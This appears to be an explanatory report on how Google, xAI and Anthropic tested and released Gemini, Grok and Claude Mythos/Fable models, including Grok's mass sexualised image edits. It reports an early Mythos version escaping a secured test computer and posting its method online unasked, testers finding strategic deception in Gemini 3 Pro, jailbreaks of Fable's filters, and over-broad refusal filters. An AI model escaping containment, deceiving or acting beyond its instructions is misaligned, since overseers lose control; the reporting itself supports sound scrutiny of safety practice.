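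If a model stays under Google's alert thresholds, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. Google may therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on its predecessor's results and finished testing the new model afterwards. Neither version of the model card gives test dates, so outsiders can't confirm this.

The assumption held this time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold but no critical level, which is how the system should work. But the Seoul commitment is to assess a model's risks before deploying "that model", and an older model's results are weak evidence about a much more capable one.

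In August, Google defended its record by saying that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute. But it acknowledged that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release, so the institute's checks couldn't have informed the decision to launch.

### Safety scores without a starting point

The first card was eight pages long, counting the cover, though Fortune counted six. In it, Google reported five automated measures of safety and behaviour as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, Google reported them again for the same March model, using revised tests. The figures are in percentage points. A minus sign in the first three rows means that the model broke Google's rules less often, and a plus sign in the last two rows means an improvement.

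| Automated measure | April card | May revision |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking on text prompts | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Rule-breaking across several languages | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Rule-breaking on image prompts | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +12.6 | +4.3 |

Google didn't publish the rates behind these changes. A drop of 3.6 points could mean that the share of rule-breaking answers fell from 40% to 36.4%, a reduction of about a tenth, or from 4% to 0.4%, a reduction of nine-tenths.

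The card also doesn't show whether the new model was safer than Gemini 2.0 Pro, because its baseline was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was two generations old. Google may have skipped 2.0 Pro because it had released that model only as an experiment. If so, the "experimental" label, which excused a late card for one model, also left the next model's card without the most informative comparison.

The May figures show how much the results depended on the tests. The model had not changed, but its measured improvement on text almost doubled and its measured improvement on images shrank by about four-fifths. Google had refined the automated grader to reduce its errors and updated the prompts, and it warned readers not to compare the new results with those in older cards. Google was right to correct a poor test, but anyone who chose the model in April for its safety with images relied on a figure that Google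 replaced within a month.

Google published no separate safety results for audio or video. The May revision added the updated model's score of 84.8% on a video understanding test, but no results on how safely it responds to video. Google wrote only that violation rates were low "across modalities" (types of input).

This is a serious gap in a card for a multimodal model, because a recording or a video could contain the dangerous part of a request, just as a photo can. OpenAI had already published separate safety results for text and speech for GPT-4o.

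Google named over-refusal and tone as the model's main safety limitations and admitted that its refusals could sound "preachy", but gave no over-refusal rate.

### The hacking result that came later

The first card also omitted what was probably Google's most important finding, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with high-impact cyberattacks. On 16 April, the company promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon", and it later included this finding in the revised card.

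Google used 50 challenges that cover skills an attacker needs, such as finding information about a target and staying hidden. The March model solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges, 11 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones, which require the skill of an experienced professional. Google concluded that the model still lacked some skills needed for real attacks, but that a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level. It planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

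In the same document, Google answers the question about biological weapons that Transformer had raised in March. Its experts found the model's answers more detailed and accurate than its predecessor's, and sometimes potentially usable, but the model didn't consistently get users past the most difficult stages. These results were reassuring enough that Google had little to gain by holding them back, so the delay seems more likely to have come from unfinished tests than from a wish to hide the results.

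On 6 May, Google released an updated preview, for which it repeated only some of the hacking tests and, from the assurance evaluations, only those on child safety. The automated measures changed noticeably. Rule-breaking on image prompts was 2.8 points lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whereas for the March model it had been 0.8 points lower. This was an improvement, but it supports Bankston's objection to one full report per model family, because versions of a model can behave differently and a report on one may not describe the others.

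### What improved with Gemini 3 Pro

Google published the Gemini 3 Pro model card in November 2025, the same month it released the model. Google DeepMind compared the model with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and included results that had worsened, such as those on image prompts. It also added a measure of unjustified refusals, which changed by 3.7 points, apparently for the worse.

The card also has information that the Gemini 2.5 Pro cards lack. Google DeepMind lists the kinds of training data it used, including licensed data, data from users of Google products and AI-generated data. It names the products that offer the model and describes forbidden uses. It also reports that the model met the launch requirements for child safety but doesn't publish those requirements.

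The bigger change was a separate 25-page document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In it, Google explains how it identified and tested for severe risks and why it considered the model acceptable to release. For example, Google tested for manipulation in a study of 610 people. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

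The report also explains how to read the hacking scores. A challenge counts as solved if a single attempt succeeds, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. If a model has a probability $p$ of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the challenge in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.02$, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in 10 attempts and 78% in 75. Allowing repeated attempts is a sensible way to look for danger, because an attacker can also try again, but the score doesn't show how reliable the model is. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools, including web search, so the 11 hard challenges it solved are not strictly comparable with the 6 solved by Gemini 2.5 models.

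Google included some unflattering results from outside testers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts thought this could affect users in rare situations but was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was poor at avoiding detection and at understanding its own situation. Publishing the finding along with this reasoning lets readers assess Google's judgement for themselves.

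Much of what the British parliamentarians asked for is still missing. Google refers to most of the outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", doesn't say whether any were government institutes, and gives no dates for their work. They tested an earlier version of the model, which Google judged similar enough to the final one. Google named its Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made release decisions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for Gemini 3 Pro it refers only to "internal decision making processes".

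Google also changed its severe-risk standards between the two models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a related model, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under a new version of the framework. Google considers the new standard better matched to real-world harm because it is based on the additional damage a model might cause, not mainly on the model's abilities. That may well be an improvement, but Google doesn't report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold. Google kept safeguards for these risks as a precaution.

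The ordinary safety results still don't include underlying rates or separate results for audio or video. The severe-risk report groups its findings by type of danger rather than type of input. A company that wants to let customers upload recordings to Gemini 3 Pro therefore has to find out for itself how safely the model handles them.

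## Grok's image editing on X, 2025 to 2026: sexualised pictures of real people

In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, which Grok posted on X, the social network xAI owned at the time. xAI's model cards for Grok included no tests of photo editing. This gap did more harm than the lack of separate audio and video safety results in Google's cards for Gemini.

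### A photo editor in the replies

According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), X has been building Grok into its service since 2024 to generate text and images for users and add context to their posts. Users could also mention Grok's X account beneath someone else's photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply.

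This took most of the effort out of making a fake. Previously, someone had to find a tool, upload a photo and look for somewhere to share the result. On X the photo was already there, and the fake appeared where the woman and her followers could see it.

The first reports of Grok undressing women in photos date from May 2025. In December, xAI made image generation and editing available to all users, according to a Virginia state lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026). Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, about 14 times as many, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions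 of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Competitors had been more careful. OpenAI blocked edits to realistic photos of children when it released GPT-4o's image generator, and when Google resumed generating pictures of people in 2024, it limited the feature to subscribers.

### Estimates of the scale

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, published an early outside count in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, made a count covering a single day, which TechSpot reported. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, each later published a larger estimate.

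| Who counted | Sample | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | One day of Grok's posts | 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised |

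Applying the Times' 41% to all 4.4 million images gives 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH estimated about three million sexualised pictures of men, women and children in 11 days.

CCDH's estimate for children rests on a much smaller count. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that number up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made, a total that appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*:

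$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.6 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}000$$

The count of 101 would vary by chance between random samples of the same size, typically by about $\sqrt{101}$, or roughly 10, in either direction. A 95% range therefore runs from about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The same calculation gives a margin of less than one percentage point for the 65% figure.

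Sampling error is therefore a minor problem for the headline figure of three million, and the definition of "sexualised" matters much more. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, as well as people in sexual positions. It also didn't examine the original photos, the users' requests or whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images may show invented people, or users who edited pictures of themselves, so the number of victims could be far lower than three million, though still very large.

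People have sometimes repeated these figures with too much confidence. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of a range, and an image that CCDH classed as sexualised might not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of its images showed someone whom Google's Gemini judged to be 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share for children, but the two numbers measure different things because the 2% includes ordinary pictures of young people, some of them 18-year-old adults.

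Despite these differences, all the larger counts imply thousands of sexualised images an hour. Oh found that the other leading websites for such pictures together produced 79 an hour, so Grok's account produced about 85 times as many. Every count in the table covers only what Grok posted publicly on X. Nobody outside the company could count the pictures people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

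X was also slow to remove the images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

### First a payment, then blocks

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. According to Conger and colleagues, this reduced the number of images significantly. Payment can discourage casual abuse, and it makes users easier to trace, but it doesn't limit what a paying user can make. The law firm Crowell & Moring recounts that critics called the change "monetizing abuse". The change also applied only to requests made to Grok's account. Free users could still edit pictures with a separate button on X, in the Grok app and on the Grok website.

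On 14 January, X announced restrictions on what Grok's pictures could show. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, X would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It would also block the creation of pictures of real people in "bikinis, underwear and similar attire" in places where such pictures are illegal. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, read the announcement differently and understood the ban on editing to apply only in those places as well.

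Location-based blocking follows the law closely, but the protection it gives depends on where the user is. A woman in London gains little if someone in a country with weaker laws can make the same picture of her and post it on a network her friends read.

The restrictions had some effect on X. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall must have come before the announcement of 14 January. Either xAI had already tightened its safeguards without saying so, or the remaining, paying users asked for different pictures.

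A week later, the Times found that Grok's account was ignoring most requests to put women in bikinis but still producing pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Rules that name particular garments commonly have this weakness. The rule has to describe the harm, but sexualising a person without their consent is much harder for software to recognise than a garment.

The Times also found that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. AI Forensics, working with Wired, had found that both could produce far more explicit images than Grok's account on X. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

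By 19 March, xAI had limited its image tool in the app and on the website to paying subscribers as well. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to evading the safeguards were circulating openly. Some of those pictures may have been older than the restrictions, so they are better evidence that images were poorly removed than that the filters were failing.

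There is less evidence about xAI's API than about the other channels. The Times tested X, the app and the website, but did not report whether programmers could still request such edits through the API.

### Why a limit on X left the app open

The January restrictions covered edits requested from Grok's account on X. Those requests passed through X's own software, which could check whether the user had paid, where they were and what they wanted. Requests made in the Grok app reached xAI's image generator without the same checks, and the generator could still make the restricted pictures.

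Some users who are blocked on one channel will switch to another. Suppose that people request 100,000 sexualised edits a day on X and a new filter stops 90% of them. If users then repeat a fifth of the blocked requests in an app with no filter, they get 18,000 pictures there, in addition to the 10,000 that the filter on X missed. The total falls by 72%, but someone who measured only X would report a fall of 90%.

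Closing the public channel still matters, even if some users move to a private app. A picture made there does not automatically appear beneath the victim's own post, and many people who join in a public craze would never look for a separate app. But outside researchers cannot see private use, and victims may learn of a picture only after someone shares it.

xAI could have covered every channel by checking pictures at the point where the image generator returns them, before any product displays them. OpenAI's checks on finished pictures work roughly this way. The company could also have trained the image model to refuse such edits. Both methods make mistakes, but a developer would need to fix those mistakes only once.

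### What xAI's model cards measured

In December 2025, xAI's model cards showed excellent refusal scores. For the Grok 4 card, xAI wrote thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, translated them into six languages, and had another model judge whether Grok refused. The proportion of requests answered was 0.00, rounded to two decimal places, for both the website and API versions, and at most 0.01 with jailbreaks added. xAI also described input filters that reject requests for several kinds of content, including child sexual abuse material.

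These scores are compatible with what happened on X because xAI tested Grok on written requests, without photographs, and judged whether it answered them. The model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast report no test of Grok altering a picture of a person.

The tests also focused on other harms. The Grok 4 Fast card lists 12 kinds of forbidden activity. Three concern the sexual abuse of children, and the rest include terrorism, drugs, weapons and hacking. The list does not include sexualised pictures of real adults who haven't consented. xAI gives a ban on adult content as an example of an extra restriction that users can add, which implies that the model allowed such content by default.

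xAI also told Grok to refuse only when a request demonstrates "clear intent" to commit a crime. This keeps over-refusal low, and it works reasonably well for written questions about bombs. A request to edit a photo rarely includes the age of the person in it, or whether she agreed. Virginia's lawsuit quotes xAI's system prompts as telling Grok to "assume good intent" and as stating that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. Virginia could quote these instructions because xAI publishes its system prompts, which few developers do. This openness gave outsiders better evidence about Grok's handling of images than the model cards did.

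xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* on 7 April 2026, three months after the flood of images. According to the card, the model takes in text and images but produces only text. On X and the Grok website, it makes pictures by calling a separate tool, Grok Imagine. The card covers the model that passes on the request, and xAI reports no safety test of Grok Imagine there, nor does it discuss the events of January or the restrictions that followed.

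The card does add information about other risks. xAI fine-tuned Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests. Outside evaluators tested an early version's refusals, mainly for catastrophic risks. In an automated audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat scenarios, compared with 33% for Grok 4.1. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 had the higher rate, at 32% compared with 20%. xAI attributes this to Grok 4.20 being better at following system prompts.

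xAI reused its refusal test from the Grok 4 model card, and Grok 4.20 again answered harmful requests at a rate of 0.00. On a separate set of malicious tasks that require tools, its violation rate was 30%, compared with the 14% xAI had reported for Grok 4. The test conditions may have differed between the two models, but the near-perfect chat scores clearly don't carry over to tasks that use tools.

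Testing image editing would have been practical. xAI could have paid adults for the use of their photos, had testers request harmful and harmless edits, and published how often Grok produced sexualised images and how often it refused harmless edits. OpenAI had published both kinds of figure for GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, nine months before xAI opened image editing to everyone.

### The company's defence

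xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, argues that the people who request such pictures are responsible for them. In its response to the lawsuits, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. It described attempts to create such material as a serious crime and said that the people responsible "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law". According to AsiaOne, it also said that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics".

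The company has acted on this argument by suing users. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the first case, filed in July 2026 against a South Carolina man whom the company accused of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. By November the company had brought at least three such lawsuits.

Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. Both his statement and CCDH's count could be true, because CCDH also counted images of children in underwear and swimwear. He dismissed British moves against the service as "any excuse for censorship".

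xAI is right that users made the requests and that many of those users may have broken the law. But Grok made the pictures and published them from its own account, which a maker of ordinary photo software doesn't do. The sharp fall in mid-January also weakens the defence. If xAI's changes caused it, the company could have made those changes before it gave the feature to everyone.

### Regulators and courts

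Governments that could block the service responded fastest. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok on 10 and 11 January, and the Philippines followed a few days later. All three had restored access by 1 February after the company promised or introduced new safeguards. India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content and review Grok's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated the country's privacy law.

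Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open. In February it announced an audit of Grok on X, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*).

Ofcom is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risk of deepfakes spreading on its network. The investigation doesn't include xAI, because British law limits Ofcom's power over images that people create with standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026). Like X's restrictions, it therefore largely leaves out the standalone Grok app, which produced the more explicit pictures. However, Britain's privacy regulator has opened its own investigations into both X and xAI.

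In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that X had fixed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom has made no findings on the remaining duties and plans another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

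The EU opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the issues under investigation, including whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk, and that X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December.

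In the United States, California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws on 23 November. Virginia accuses the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards and is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* that people who say Grok made naked images from photos of them as children have also sued. When SpaceX filed to go public, it estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

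An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced its existing one. She is right to complain about enforcement after ten months without a decision, but the Commission's case covers only Grok's role on X. A rule aimed at the AI tools themselves could also apply to Grok's app and website.

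## Claude Mythos, 2026: a model first offered only to selected organisations

xAI opened Grok's image editing to everyone without publishing a test of it. In April 2026, Anthropic did almost the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release. It published a system card of more than 240 pages for a model that the public couldn't use.

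### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April together with a programme for defending important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old. Attackers could use the same ability to break into banks or hospitals. Anthropic expected other developers to develop models with this ability soon, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before then.

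The 11 launch partners included three companies that run large cloud platforms (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services) and two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement doesn't name them.

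Partners could use the model only for defensive security work, such as scanning their own code or open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Approved organisations could use the model through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Nobody else could use it through any channel, including the Claude app. The restriction therefore applied to customers whichever service they used, unlike X's first limits on Grok, which left the same image generator open in another app.

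### The evidence behind the decision

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview* system card (2026) attributes the decision to limit the model's release largely to its cybersecurity skills. Older security tests had become too easy to be informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the hacking challenges Anthropic used from the Cybench benchmark, in every one of 10 attempts.

Anthropic gave more weight to work on real software. Mythos Preview had a success rate of 83% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in open-source projects, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. In a separate test, Opus 4.6 exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, although almost every success used the same two flaws and the test left out some of the browser's protections.

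The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours, Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The results are good evidence that it could attack a small, poorly defended company, but they do not show that it could break into a well-defended organisation such as a bank.

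According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its third version, from February 2026, puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk than on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The card's summary under the policy covers four categories: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and automated research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. None of the categories concerns customers using the model for cyberattacks, although Google's framework has a threshold for that.

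Anthropic therefore held the model back on its own judgement. This was more cautious than its policy required, but the policy wouldn't oblige the company to do the same with the next model.

Before giving staff an early version on 24 February, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, a precaution it had not taken before. The check missed some problems. In one later test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher running the test. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic adjusted the training and saw no incidents this severe with the final version, but it still urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to undo.

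Anthropic monitored partners' hacking requests with probes but didn't block them, since many defenders develop exploits as part of their jobs. For these requests, vetting the customers in effect replaced blocking. Anthropic kept its blocking filters for chemical and biological weapons.

### Images played no visible part

Mythos Preview can interpret images but produces only text. The card measures its skill with charts, screenshots and scientific figures. On questions about figures from biology papers, it scored 89.0% with software tools, compared with 75.1% for Opus 4.6. The card's table of contents lists no section on harmful requests that involve images. In the closest safety test, the model refused 93.75% of harmful tasks on a computer with a graphical interface.

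Anthropic's reasons for withholding the model don't include image risks, which makes sense because the model can't generate fake photos and its users were security teams. The restricted audience also made ordinary safety scores less urgent. Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.8% of harmful requests, compared with 99.3% for Opus 4.6, mainly because it mishandled more than a quarter of those about illegal drugs. That weakness would matter a great deal in a consumer app but hardly at all to a team looking for bugs in Linux. The model refused only 0.06% of harmless requests.

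### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the same model with different filters

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its existing Mythos Preview users. The two use the same underlying model but differ in their safety filters. Google, by contrast, had post-trained two versions of Gemini 1.0 for different products.

Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). If a classifier flags the request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A harmless question that is flagged therefore gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

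Anthropic set the filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. As with GPT-4o's voice classifier, most of those interventions were probably false alarms, because real attacks are rare. The biology filter was especially broad, "sometimes comically" so according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

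A public bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably couldn't prevent them all, so it began keeping all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. The rule also covered use through other companies' cloud platforms, so users couldn't avoid the monitoring by switching to those platforms, but business customers lost some privacy.

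### Withdrawn after three days

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Because Fable and Mythos share a model, any hole in Fable's filters could give users access to some of Mythos's capabilities.

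Anthropic's answer was very little. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had a strong interest in that result, but the comparison is sensible because a jailbreak adds little danger if it provides only what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic later proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they unlock beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find.

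In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The government's letter had given no details of the security concern.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Because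 of the order, the defenders Mythos 5 was meant for went without it for two weeks at the approved US organisations and longer at others.

### Wider access, up to version 5.2

Anthropic has since loosened Fable's filters and let more organisations apply for Mythos.

| Date in 2026 | Public model | Restricted model | Who could use the restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners, with about 150 more organisations added later |
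| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Existing Mythos Preview users |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted individuals and organisations |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations approved through security or life-science programmes |

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August. The filters still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

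Anyone could ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* system card (2026) reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, even though Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Companies with a Claude Enterprise account could also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly, through a product called Claude Security.

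In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access, and Glasswing members moved to one called Specialized Access. Life scientists apply through a separate programme. Version 5.2 keeps the split between public and restricted versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one model, with strong security and biology safeguards on the Fable version.

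The filters now make little difference to users for most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a set of scientific computing tasks. Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price for Mythos Preview. Anthropic still keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, but it is preparing a system to run the monitoring on data stored by the customer.

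### How much time defenders gained

The main argument for releasing such a model to defenders first is that they can fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into almost all software. He contrasted Mythos with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 out of general caution and which turned out to be harmless.

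A restricted release also gives the developer time to build and test filters. Anthropic planned to try its new security safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before relying on them for a public Mythos-class model. Nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic judged them strong enough for Fable 5.

Rivals caught up quickly, at least in part. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI had estimated in February that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models performed well above that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

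In May, AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the simulated company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete AISI's second simulation. The newer version also outperformed GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. Completing the second simulation is stronger evidence of progress.

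The length of the head start therefore depends on what one counts. Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, though they can't have started much before late February, so they had between two and eight weeks before the public could use GPT-5.5, which had its own restrictions. They had roughly five months before Fable 5.1 let everyone search source code for flaws, although Claude Opus 5 already allowed this. Approved users still have an advantage as of December in the most dangerous work, such as writing exploits.

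A few weeks can be worth having, but not if repairs are slow. Suppose defenders fix 5% of the remaining flaws each week. After $t$ weeks, the share they have fixed is

$$1-0.95^t$$

That comes to about 10% after two weeks, 37% after nine and 66% after 21. Customers then have to install the fixes, and attackers can study a flaw once it is public. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The best measure of what the delay achieved would be the number of flaws defenders fixed before rivals caught up. In April, Anthropic could name only a few examples and promised a public report on the fixes within 90 days.

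OpenAI released its general model at once and restricted only the more permissive versions. Its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme has three tiers: the public GPT-5.5 with standard filters, a version with looser filters for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, The Decoder explains. GPT-5.5-Cyber opened as a limited preview on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). Individual users of the most permissive models must turn on stronger account security, IT Brief New Zealand reports, and OpenAI forbids organisations to pass their access on to customers. OpenAI's approach gave the public a strong model sooner but relied on filters from the first day. The two companies' schemes have since grown more alike, and Google's Fairwind Program also gives priority to security defenders.

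### Who chooses, and who can check

A restricted release lets a private company decide whose software gets protection first. Anthropic first chose mostly very large American companies, several of them its business partners or rivals. A regional hospital or a small software firm abroad may have needed the help more.

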